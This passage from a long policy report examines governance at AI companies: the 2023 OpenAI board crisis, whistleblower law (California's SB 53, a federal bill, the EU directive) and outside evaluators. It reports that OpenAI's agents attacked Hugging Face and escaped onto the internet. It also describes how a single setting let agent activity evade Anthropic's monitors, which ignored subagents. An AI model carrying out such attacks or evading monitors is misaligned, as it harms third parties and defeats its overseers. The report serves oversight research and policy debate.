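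This secrecy let the evidence reach the board without the knowledge of the person it concerned, but it also meant that nobody tested the evidence. Sutskever conceded that he had believed what Murati told him and had not checked some of it with the people involved.

On 17 November the board removed Altman. It said he had not been "consistently candid" with it but gave no examples. According to Keach Hagey, the directors felt unable to reveal that Murati had provided some of the most detailed evidence. Employees and investors therefore had to judge the decision without seeing the evidence for it.

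Microsoft and OpenAI's employees had strong reasons to oppose Altman's removal. Microsoft had invested $13 billion, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, openly backed Altman, as Fortune (2024) reported. Employees had been expecting to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, resigned the day Altman was removed. Farnam Street, which interviewed Brockman, reported that by the next morning he and others were at Altman's house planning a replacement company called Phoenix. Microsoft then announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. One of the signers was Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted to remove Altman. The board agreed to take Altman back on 21 November, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

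The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review Altman's dismissal. The firm interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents, but OpenAI published only a summary. According to OpenAI, WilmerHale found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety, security or the pace of development. OpenAI said the firm also found that the old board had acted within its powers but in a hurry, without a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

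WilmerHale also found that the board's public statement, which complained about the chief executive's candour, gave the board's reasons accurately. The directors may not have thought any particular product dangerous, but if they could not trust the chief executive's reports, they could not rely on what they heard about safety either. The crisis may therefore have involved safety, although the summary is often taken to mean that it did not. The summary does not say whether each of the board's complaints was true.

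OpenAI's directors used their strongest power when they fired Sam Altman, but they could not keep him out. Sharing more evidence might have won over some employees, but it would have exposed Murati. Many others would still have wanted to protect their jobs and shares.

### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board formed its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. At first the committee only made recommendations, and Altman was a member. In September 2024 it became independent under Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University (OpenAI, *An update on our safety & security practices*, 2024). It can delay a release until its safety concerns are resolved, according to OpenAI (2025).

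When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Delaware and California secured further conditions. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) records that the committee's chair must not sit on the board of the for-profit company. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Kolter, the chair, can still attend that board's meetings and receive all the safety and security information its directors get. These conditions keep him independent of the business, but they do not help if executives withhold information from the directors.

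Kolter testified in Musk's lawsuit that the committee had used its power to delay model releases, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that follows OpenAI's restructuring.

Much less is known about the committee's part in the Hugging Face incident. On 24 July 2026, four days after OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, a spokesperson told Forlini (2026), in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, that the committee was overseeing the company's review, so the committee presumably knew by then. According to OpenAI's technical report, the teams handling the incident reported regularly to executive leadership. The report describes the committee as providing "independent Board-level oversight" but does not give the date it was informed. OpenAI has not disclosed whether the committee heard about the internet access that staff saw in May or the takeover of the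 software store that responders found on 5 July. InternetUA, drawing on TechCrunch, reported that Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents by 11 September. Senator Richard Blumenthal has asked questions about the committee.

The committee may have had no reason to ask about the agents earlier. OpenAI never intended to release the model behind most of the attack, so nobody would have brought it to the committee for a release decision. The committee's remit covers safety and security practices across OpenAI, but someone has to tell it when a practice fails. A rule requiring executives to report any unauthorised internet access by an agent to the committee within a day would have applied in May, if the team that saw the access had told the executives.

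A reorganisation may have changed who prepares the committee's information. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI broke up its Preparedness team at the end of July and divided the work among other teams. OpenAI denies disbanding the team and says the leaders of that research all report to its head of safety. TNW acknowledges a good argument for spreading the work out, since a central team can become a place where people file warnings and forget them. However, directors may then have to combine several partial assessments themselves.

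OpenAI's board gained more technical expertise in September, when Paul Christiano, a prominent AI alignment researcher, joined the committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4 percent within a year and 15 percent within three. An employee could expect him to understand a technical concern, which BART's employees could hardly expect of their directors.

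### The case for and against going directly to directors

Managers have a serious argument against giving employees direct access to the board. They know which faults are common, what other teams have found and whether a fix is already under way. A director who hears from one engineer gets only one side, and may act on that engineer's mistake or grudge. If every employee with a complaint wrote to the board, its members could not read all the messages, and managers would lose the chance to solve problems quickly. OpenAI's crisis supports this argument to some extent, because the directors acted on evidence that Altman had no chance to answer.

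The people best able to judge the evidence may also be defending their own decision. At BART, managers had almost three years to answer Hjortsvang's memos before Helix raised the matter with the board. Sutskever's evidence concerned the chief executive, so sending it through management would have defeated its purpose. Managers also have less reason to answer a concern properly if they know it cannot go further.

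The managers' argument is about who should judge the evidence, and a board can receive a concern without judging it alone. A director could pass the technical claim, without the sender's name, to an engineer who does not report to the executives involved, and ask management for a written answer by a fixed date. The board would then see both sides. To limit the number of messages, a rule could require employees to raise concerns with their managers first, unless the danger is urgent or the concern is about those managers.

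Such a procedure would have served BART's directors better than a public contest between a consultant and the contractors. It would not have saved OpenAI's old board, whose main difficulty began after it had made its decision. It also works only if directors are willing to protect the sender. The BART engineers lost their jobs about a week after the board's vote, and Unger records no attempt by the board to stop the dismissals.

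## Confidentiality agreements and whistleblower law

BART's engineers took their complaints to a director of the agency that employed them. An employee of an AI company who wants to take hers outside, to a state official, a journalist or another company, has usually signed a contract that restricts what she may tell them. Whistleblower law overrides such contracts in some cases, depending on who she is, whom she tells and what kind of danger she reports, so she can easily misjudge whether it protects her.

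### The contracts

Technology companies often have employees sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a promise not to share confidential information outside the company. Some also use a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company, which can cover criticism based only on public facts. Under an NDA alone, Ruth could not show a reporter the logs of her 200 test runs, but she could say publicly that her employer releases models too early. A non-disparagement agreement would forbid that criticism too.

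AI companies pay their staff partly in equity (shares or similar rights), which vests, or becomes the employee's own, after a period of work. If the contract lets the company cancel vested equity, a former employee who speaks out can lose pay she has already earned.

Trade-secret law restricts Ruth even without a contract. A trade secret is information, such as model weights or an unpublished training method, that has economic value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from the legal research organisation LawAI, explains the main exception, which dates from 2016. A person may disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Ruth could therefore give her logs to a lawyer if she suspected a violation. The exception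 does not cover giving them to a reporter, or reporting a danger that breaks no law.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, the company's exit paperwork required departing employees to sign a contract with broad non-disclosure and non-disparagement terms or give up their vested equity. The contract barred them from criticising OpenAI for life. Kokotajlo refused to sign. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the equity he risked at nearly $2 million.

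William Saunders, another former OpenAI researcher, told a Senate hearing in September 2024 that people who signed the agreement could not tell anybody they had done so, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025). Silence from former staff during the years OpenAI used these terms is therefore poor evidence that they had no concerns, since outsiders did not know who had agreed not to voice them.

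After the press reported the terms, OpenAI apologised and promised to leave them out of future contracts. But as LawAI points out, the law that allowed them did not change. American courts generally let adults sign away their rights. A court may refuse to enforce an NDA against a whistleblower on public policy grounds, but the employee must decide whether to speak before knowing how a judge will rule.

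In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower law did not help because it protects reports of illegal acts, while many of the risks they feared came from conduct that was still legal. They asked AI companies to give up agreements that bar criticism over risk, to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and to tolerate open criticism. They also asked companies not to punish anyone who published confidential information about risks after other routes had failed. Companies were likely to resist this last request because the employee would judge whether the other routes had failed.

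Lawyers for the OpenAI employees also complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They argued that OpenAI's agreements broke an SEC rule against NDAs that make no exception for reporting securities violations to the agency. The complaint was a clever use of the available law, but the rule mainly helps someone who thinks a company has misled investors, and a company can release a dangerous model without doing that. According to his office, Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, wrote to Sam Altman about the agreements the same year.

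### Dangers that break no law

The United States has no general whistleblower law for private companies. Congress has protected workers in particular industries, such as railways and food processing, and the states have added their own laws. California matters most for AI. Its general statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to a government agency or to someone with authority inside the company.

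LawAI gives a hypothetical example that section 1102.5 does not cover. A company's internal tests show that a model, with a little coaxing, gives very effective help to someone making a biological weapon, and the company releases it anyway. If no law forbids the release, an employee who warns the government has not reported a violation, so the statute does not protect her.

Other states have dealt with this gap. Illinois protects an employee who believes in good faith that her employer's activity poses "a substantial and specific danger" to employees, public health or safety, and New York's law has similar wording. Either law would probably protect Ruth, who fears that an agent will place cancelled drug orders, if she worked in that state.

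### California's SB 53

California addressed dangerous but legal AI in Senate Bill 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. The law includes whistleblower provisions. It applies to frontier developers, which it defines by the computing power they use in training, and has extra requirements for those with annual revenue above $500 million. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text.

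**Who may report.** SB 53 defines a "covered employee" as someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include theft of a model's weights that causes harm, a loss of control that injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that a broad reading of the definition could include everyone who works on information security, while a narrow one might include only part of the safety team.

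Under SB 53, a covered employee may report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage to property. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Risks from lawful federal government activity do not count. Covered employees may also report violations of SB 53's transparency rules, such as a misleading public statement about catastrophic risk.

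Covered employees may report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over them, or another covered employee who has the power to investigate or correct the problem. The list does not include journalists or other companies.

Large developers must give covered employees an internal channel for anonymous reports. The company must update the reporter every month on its investigation and what it has done in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the reporter accuses of wrongdoing.

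An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. She has to show that her report probably contributed to the punishment. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action for legitimate reasons without the report. A judge can issue a temporary order while the case continues, and has to consider whether the company's conduct is frightening other employees into silence. The court can also award her lawyers' fees.

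The quarterly rule would have helped with several of the board-level failures. Had it existed when Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote his security memo, a similar report might have reached OpenAI's directors without his name on it. But LawAI identifies a flaw in the rule. An employee may use the anonymous channel if she believes her claim in good faith, but the law protects her from retaliation only if she also has reasonable cause to believe it. If her identity comes out and a court finds her belief honest but poorly founded, she has no claim under this provision. The Labor Commissioner can impose fines of only up to $10,000 per violation, at most 0.002 percent of a large developer's annual revenue, so a lawsuit by the employee is the more serious deterrent.

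The law's clause on what employees may report refers to foreseeable risk, so the text does not support San Francisco Public Press's argument that the law mostly protects people who report harm after it has happened. The list of incidents that have already caused harm helps to define which employees the law covers. An employee does not have to prove her forecast, but she does have to form a reasonable belief about the scale of a disaster that has no precedent. LawAI observes that, read literally, the threshold excludes a risk of 49 deaths.

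### Three employees

Suppose tests at Ruth's company show that an unreleased model can give expert help with a biological weapon. The company plans to release it behind a filter that Ruth, Amir and Joan consider too weak. Ruth assesses risks, Amir is an engineer who builds products with the model, and Joan is a contractor hired to look for ways around the filter. Each considers telling the attorney general about the danger. Later they discover that the company has also published a false account of its tests.

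| | Does California protect a report of the danger? | Does it protect a report of the false statement? |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth, risk assessor | Yes | Yes |
| Amir, product engineer | Probably not | Yes, under the general statute |
| Joan, contractor | No, unless a court treats her as an employee | No, with the same exception |

Amir's position depends partly on what his company has promised. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. If the framework rules out releasing such a model, the release violates SB 53, and Amir can report it like any other illegal act. If the framework is vague, he may have no violation to report, so the law gives companies a small additional reason to promise little.

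The federal trade-secret exception still applies to Joan, so she could tell the attorney general in confidence about the false statement without being liable for revealing a trade secret. But her client could stop hiring her. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, think a good lawyer could argue that the law covers certain contractors, but few contractors will want to be the first to test that argument in court.

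Even Ruth has less protection than the table suggests. She originally worried about an agent that keeps working after she tells it to stop. That may count as evading a user's control, but a wrong drug order would usually harm one patient or a few. Many such errors in different hospitals could harm hundreds of people and still not be "a single incident". So her letter to a state agency about the pharmacy fault would probably fall outside SB 53, unless she also reported a violation of law.

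The two OpenAI employees who reportedly warned executives about security before the attack on Hugging Face might have had the same difficulty. SB 53 lists an autonomous cyberattack as one of the dangers, but they would have needed reason to expect more than $1 billion of damage or more than 50 serious casualties.

### Secrets and who may report them

Early drafts of SB 53 would have protected Joan, because they covered contractors and board members as well as every employee. An expert panel convened by Newsom had also recommended covering contractors. San Francisco Public Press found that amendments made between 2 and 5 September 2025 removed this broader coverage. The law's author, Senator Scott Wiener, said he could not recall the details. The final law was broader in one respect, because it set the casualty threshold at 50, down from more than 100 in an earlier version.

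Companies argue for a narrow law on grounds of secrecy. Sunny Gandhi, whose organisation Encode AI co-sponsored the bill, said that AI companies worried about their trade secrets and about more abuse if the protections covered more people. LawAI gives a stronger version of the argument, which is that if the law protected every disclosure about a frontier model, a company could obtain a rival's weights or methods by hiring one of the rival's employees. Public disclosures could also endanger people, because an accurate description of how to get weapons advice from a model would help someone who wants it.

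Advocates of broader protection reply that it already works in other industries with trade secrets, such as aircraft manufacturing. Federal laws for aviation, motor vehicles and railways protect contractors as well as employees, including when they report a hazard before anyone is hurt. SB 53 also has safeguards for sensitive information, exempting whistleblowers' reports from California's public-records law and requiring the attorney general to strongly consider trade secrets and security before passing a report on.

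The security argument is a good reason to limit who receives a report, but a weaker reason to exclude contractors, who would send the same information to the same official as employees would. The companies can still answer that contractors move between competitors more often than employees do, and that every extra reporter brings some risk of a malicious or mistaken report. That risk seems modest when the report goes to an attorney general in confidence, while excluding contractors has a serious downside because AI companies use them heavily for safety testing.

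### The federal bill and the defence amendment

In May 2025, three Republican and three Democratic U.S. senators, including Grassley, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), from Senator Chris Coons's office, cites the chilling effect of companies' severance agreements and NDAs as the reason for the bill. The bill is broader than California's law in most respects.

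| | SB 53's provisions on dangers | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|
| People | Employees responsible for the risk of critical incidents | Current and former employees and contractors |
| Size of danger | More than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage in one incident | "Substantial and specific" |
| Receivers outside the company | State attorney general, federal authorities | Regulators, law enforcement, any member of Congress |
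| Contracts | Developers may not use them to prevent protected reports | Nobody can sign the rights away or be forced into arbitration first |
| Main remedies | Court orders, lawyers' fees | The job back, double back pay, damages |

The federal bill would also protect reports of security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI. Aschenbrenner's memo to OpenAI's directors was about such lapses. The bill would not have covered the document he shared with outside researchers, because they are not among the recipients it allows.

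Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but object to some of its wording. The bill protects an employee who reports a "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger, rather than the danger itself. They argue that she would have to establish both the danger and the poor response, and that a company could defend itself by pointing to any response, however cosmetic. The bill softens this problem by requiring only a reasonable belief that the failure occurred. But an employee who wants to warn a regulator the day after discovering a hazard may still find it hard to argue that her company has already failed to respond.

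Gitau and colleagues also point out that the bill covers violations of federal law but not of state law. If Amir reported the false statement, which violates SB 53, he would have to rely on California law for protection unless the statement also broke a federal law or concealed a serious danger. The bill does not mention equity either. Someone in Kokotajlo's position could argue that cancelling his shares was illegal discrimination, but Gitau and colleagues want Congress to settle the point in the bill's text.

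In July 2026 the bill was still in the Senate committee that first received it, according to PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Grassley and Coons had also filed nearly identical protections in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The Congressional Record (2026) shows that the amendment was "ordered to lie on the table", meaning the senators had filed it but not yet formally proposed it. By 15 October the full House had passed its version of the defence bill and the Senate's version had cleared the Armed Services Committee, according to Cooper and Burke (2026) in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. At that point neither Grassley's bill nor the amendment was law.

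Other proposals are at an earlier stage. *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), from Congressman Jay Obernolte's office, is a June discussion draft with its own whistleblower provisions. *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026), from Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's office, announces an October bill to protect people who disclose wrongdoing at companies under the Federal Trade Commission, the agency Shane Jones wrote to about Microsoft's image generator. The bill could help employees of deployers, whom SB 53 covers only if their company also trains frontier models.

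### Reporting in Europe

The European Union passed a general whistleblower directive in 2019. It covers contractors, shareholders and job applicants as well as employees, and gives some protection to colleagues and relatives who might face retaliation over a report. Article 87 of the EU's AI Act applies the directive to breaches of that Act, and was due to take effect on 2 August 2026.

Like California's general statute, the directive mainly covers breaches of law, so an employee's protection depends on which duties are already in force. The Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the duties for high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028. Until then, an employee who finds that such a system lacks a safeguard required only by those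 duties has no breach to report.

The directive goes further than either American text by protecting some disclosures to the public. An employee can qualify if she reported to the authorities and they took no suitable action in time, or if she has good reason to fear an imminent danger to the public. This protection resembles the most contentious request in the Right to Warn letter.

Ganz and Koch report that the EU's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, has opened a whistleblowing channel, and they suggest that American insiders may use it if they find no expert office in the US. The AI Office is neither California's attorney general nor a US federal authority, so the state's SB 53 does not list it as a recipient for reports. A California employer might therefore treat an employee's report to the office as a breach of her NDA.

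### A dismissal with two explanations

Even when a law clearly covers an employee's report, she has to show that she was punished for making it. OpenAI's dismissal of Ryan Beiermeister, its vice-president of product policy, shows how difficult this can be. She had opposed a planned "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT produce sexual content. Altman had defended the plan in October 2025, telling critics that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*). OpenAI fired Beiermeister in early January 2026, after a leave of absence.

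The Wall Street Journal broke the story, and Landymore's *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”* summarises both sides. OpenAI says the executive sexually discriminated against a male employee. She denies it, and Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague* quotes her calling the allegation "absolutely false". OpenAI also said that her departure was unrelated to the issues she had raised. Sayidali and colleagues report that those issues included child safety and that the company dismissed her within weeks of her objections.

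The timing is suspicious, but it proves little. An executive who argues with colleagues about a product can also mistreat one of them, and a company has to deal with a discrimination complaint whatever the accused person thinks of its products. A court choosing between the explanations would want to know when the complaint arrived, who decided to fire her, whether those people resented her objections, and how OpenAI had treated others who faced similar complaints. The company holds nearly all of that evidence and has a legitimate reason to protect the colleague's privacy.

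SB 53 eases this problem by making the company prove that it would have acted anyway, but Beiermeister probably could not use that rule, because sexual content in a chatbot is far from the catastrophic risks the law describes. Under the federal bill, she would have to show a reasonable belief that adult mode posed a substantial and specific danger and that OpenAI had not responded appropriately. OpenAI could point to whatever safeguards it had planned.

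Gitau and colleagues propose a rule under which a court would presume retaliation if an employer punished someone within 90 days of a protected report, unless the employer proved otherwise. This would help employees whose only evidence of retaliation is the timing. It would also give an employee who expects discipline a reason to file a safety report first. A court could allow for that by checking whether the disciplinary case began before the report, so dated records would help both sides. An employee who puts her concern in writing before anyone complains about her can prove which came first, though not why her employer acted.

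## Sharing concerns with outside evaluators

Whistleblower law matters most to an employee who goes outside the company without permission. An outside evaluator, however, has been invited in by the company, which may have told some employees to answer its questions. Ruth could show a visiting evaluator the logs of her 200 test runs if the evaluator's contract covers them and her company lets her talk to the evaluator. If she tells the evaluator more than her company wanted, her legal position is weak, because California's SB 53 does not list evaluators among the people to whom an employee may report a danger.

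### How an evaluator gets information

Until 2026 most outside evaluators worked remotely. They sent requests to a model and studied its replies, which shows what the model can do but says little about how the company supervises it. An evaluator who wants to know whether anybody reads a monitor's alerts has to see the company's own systems and talk to its staff. That usually requires the developer's consent, and the two sides then have to agree on terms. A concern can get lost at any of these steps:

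| Step | What the two sides settle | How a concern can get lost |
|---|---|---|
| Invitation or contract | Whether an evaluation happens, and when | The developer invites nobody |
| Scope | Which systems, dates and questions the evaluator examines | The concern lies outside them |
| Access | On-site or remote work, and which logs, models and documents | The evaluator never sees the log that shows the problem |
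| Staff contacts | Whom the evaluator may question | The employee who knows is not among them, or is afraid to talk |
| Publication | What the developer may redact, and how long it has to respond | The finding stays private |
| Follow-up | Who has to answer the findings | Nobody with the power to act reads them |

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* points out that if developers decide case by case when to invite evaluators, they may invite them mainly when they expect a good result. A developer's lawyers may also want to withhold documents from an evaluator, because a court can later order the evaluator to hand them over. A federal court once made the bank Capital One produce a security consultant's report on a data breach.

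An employee's concern is most likely to reach outside evaluators when they talk with staff. People who build safety systems know things that nobody has written down, and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* expects some of them to tell evaluators about worries they have not raised with management. It lists this among the reasons a developer might hesitate to let evaluators in, since the same informal talk can give away trade secrets. Staff may also censor themselves around an evaluator or move sensitive discussions to channels the evaluator cannot see.

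Redaction has legitimate uses, because a precise account of a security flaw would help attackers. Developers also want time to repair a flaw before anyone publishes it. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI included time for repairs in the seven principles it set out for outside assessors on 22 September 2026. Software makers also get this time under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, but the finder usually sets a date after which the flaw becomes public whether or not it has been fixed.

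### Six days at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, to investigate the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of the investigation. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR. Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood and joined them under a contract with METR.

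The three investigators originally planned to spend two days at OpenAI, from 29 to 31 July. In their first report to the company, they raised questions about how it had put together the data, so OpenAI invited them back for 5 and 6 August. In their second report, they noted that the data was incomplete, and OpenAI had them back on 15 and 16 August and supplied a broader set of transcripts. The extra time let them correct at least one misunderstanding. They had thought a term that recurred in the agents' messages was a phase of a project, and learned only on the third visit that it was an agent's name.

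OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, although nearly all the transcripts the investigators read dated from 7 July or later. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's investigation and its planned repairs. An OpenAI team had seen agents on the internet around 26 May, a month before the period began. If a member of that team had wanted to tell METR, the investigators would have had no mandate to pursue the matter.

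Within those limits, OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. But the investigators could not question the model that led the attack or inspect the infrastructure data directly, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. They also had far too much to read in six days on site, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, and it estimates that it used about $400,000 worth.

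OpenAI agreed at the outset that the investigators could publish the general scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other information that was not already public. The private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 verbatim passages of the agents' reasoning, and the company allowed thirty in the public report. The investigators paraphrased some of the others. The public report opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions".

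That statement is valuable because readers could not otherwise tell a harmless deletion from a serious one. But it applies only to the questions in scope, so it is not a general endorsement of how OpenAI handled the incident.

Wijk and colleagues also write, with unusual frankness, that they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They still stand by their conclusions. The pressure resembles the one on Morton Thiokol, which needed NASA's next order. METR had no fee to lose, but it needs a developer's permission for its next investigation.

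METR and Redwood defended the arrangement as "an excellent precedent" for independent investigations. They had a fair case, since OpenAI brought them in while its own inquiry was still running and gave them more time and data when they found gaps. Much of the criticism concerned what remained undisclosed. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed out that OpenAI's own report omitted the instructions its researchers had given the agents and lacked the kind of code and system evidence that Hugging Face's report contained. METR and Redwood could not vouch for OpenAI's report because they did not see it before publication and checking its claims was outside their scope.

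OpenAI nevertheless relied on their work when a member of Congress asked about the July incidents. In a letter of 10 August, Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, asked Sam Altman for logs, among other things. OpenAI replied on 31 August and referred him to several documents, including the METR and Redwood report. Casar called the reply insufficient because OpenAI had not released the logs. He was right that the report could not replace the logs, since its readers see only the passages that the investigators selected and OpenAI cleared.

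### Evidence the public did not see

In March 2026 a METR staff member spent three weeks inside Anthropic trying to defeat part of the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. METR found that changing a single setting could make an agent's activity appear to come from elsewhere, so the monitors would probably miss it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* quotes METR's view that the flaw was "highly non-obvious" to anyone who did not know Anthropic's infrastructure. A remote evaluator would therefore have had little chance of finding it.

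METR also found that the monitors ignored subagents (agents that another agent starts). Anthropic fixed this in less than 24 hours, although METR's public account describes no formal procedure for escalating a finding. Such a procedure may be unnecessary when a company wants to fix a fault, but it matters when the company disputes the fault or would rather not pay for the repair.

METR published its findings from Anthropic in a wider report on several developers. The developers had let METR publish without needing their approval, but the report does not mark every place where METR left out supporting context. Readers can tell that some context is missing, but not which conclusions the omissions affected.

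An evaluator could tell readers how information it cannot disclose affected its assessment. Suppose Ruth's company publishes a report calling its monitoring reliable, but shows a visiting evaluator several failures that the report omits. The evaluator is not allowed to describe the failures, but it could write that they lowered its opinion of the monitoring.

Such a sentence would be more informative than a notice of redaction alone, and Ruth's company could accept it without revealing how to evade its monitors. Readers would still have to trust the evaluator's judgement and that the company had shown the evaluator the worst failures.

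### Three dismissals

On 1 October 2026, five weeks after METR and Redwood published their report, the Wall Street Journal revealed that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact. Jasmine Wang was a programme manager.

That same day, OpenAI told CBS News that the three had broken its rules on sensitive information and had shown a pattern of misconduct (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). On 9 October it added that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the three had disclosed, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026). The company said the dismissals were unrelated to raising safety concerns or speaking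 out, and that it never fires anyone for doing so. It also praised the three for being willing to challenge ideas.

The researchers had published a four-page letter on 8 October, addressed to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Each of them also described the reason the company had given:

- Korbak says that the head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that the reason was the way he had communicated with METR. He received this explanation orally and not in writing. A security guard then took his badge and walked him out. "Talking to METR was my job", he wrote.
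- Balesni says the reason was his contact with outside safety organisations. He had been working with OpenAI's executives and board on a commitment between AI companies to keep their models' reasoning readable, so that people can monitor it. The letter says he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.
- Wang says that OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email. The company had given her the access for recruiting, and she had asked its IT staff to remove it when she no longer needed it, but they had not done so. According to Koch, Turner and Scorah, she says she opened an email by accident and reported this within minutes.

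The three also denied leaking to The Information, which had reported on 1 September that OpenAI's new Astra model might be hard to monitor.

OpenAI had not disclosed its specific reasons for the dismissals by 9 October, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). The company told Forlini that there had been a number of violations, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. Outsiders therefore could not tell which documents or messages the company objected to, who had received them, or what the three had supposedly failed to disclose. An employer can have good reasons to keep such details private, including the employees' privacy and a possible lawsuit.

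The two accounts of Korbak's case conflict less than they seem to. Talking to METR could have been his job, and he could still have told its investigators something that a rule forbade him to share. To decide whether he did, one would need to know what he sent, which rules applied to a staff contact, and whether his managers had approved similar messages before. Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024, which also involved a document shared with outside researchers, left similar questions unanswered.

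Wang's explanation of her firing does not involve evaluators, which counts against the simplest account, that OpenAI fired all three for talking to METR. But she also warned colleagues that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be next. Her explanation does not establish that unless the email was a pretext for firing her.

Whichever account is right, the dismissals probably made other employees more cautious. The letter describes current staff as "afraid to speak". Someone who sees three colleagues lose their jobs over sensitive information, and doesn't learn what they shared, can't tell what is still allowed. The safest course is to tell evaluators as little as possible, which can keep concerns from reaching them. OpenAI could have limited the damage, without discussing the three employees, by giving staff a list of what they may tell an evaluator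 without asking first.

### Embedded assessors

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper by researchers at GovAI and three other institutions, proposes a more permanent arrangement. Evaluators would work inside the developer continuously, with access comparable to that of employees who do similar risk assessments. The developer would have to grant their requests for more information unless it had a specific reason to refuse, which it would have to share with them. Other industries already work this way. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear plant, and federal bank examiners have a permanent presence at the largest American banks.

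The proposal would go well beyond what METR has been able to do so far:

| | METR at Anthropic, March 2026 | METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August 2026 | Proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and time | One person for three weeks | Three people for six days | A continuous presence |
| Subject | Part of the monitoring of internal agents | Agents' behaviour in one incident | At least monitoring, security controls and alignment |
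| Public report | Some context missing without a mark at each place | OpenAI could redact anything not already public, apart from the general scope and terms | Detailed reports every quarter, with redaction of sensitive information only |

Evaluators would escalate serious findings first to a senior safety employee, then to the board, and then to the government. The senior employee would be formally accountable for the response, and the developer would publish which recommendations it accepted and why it rejected others.

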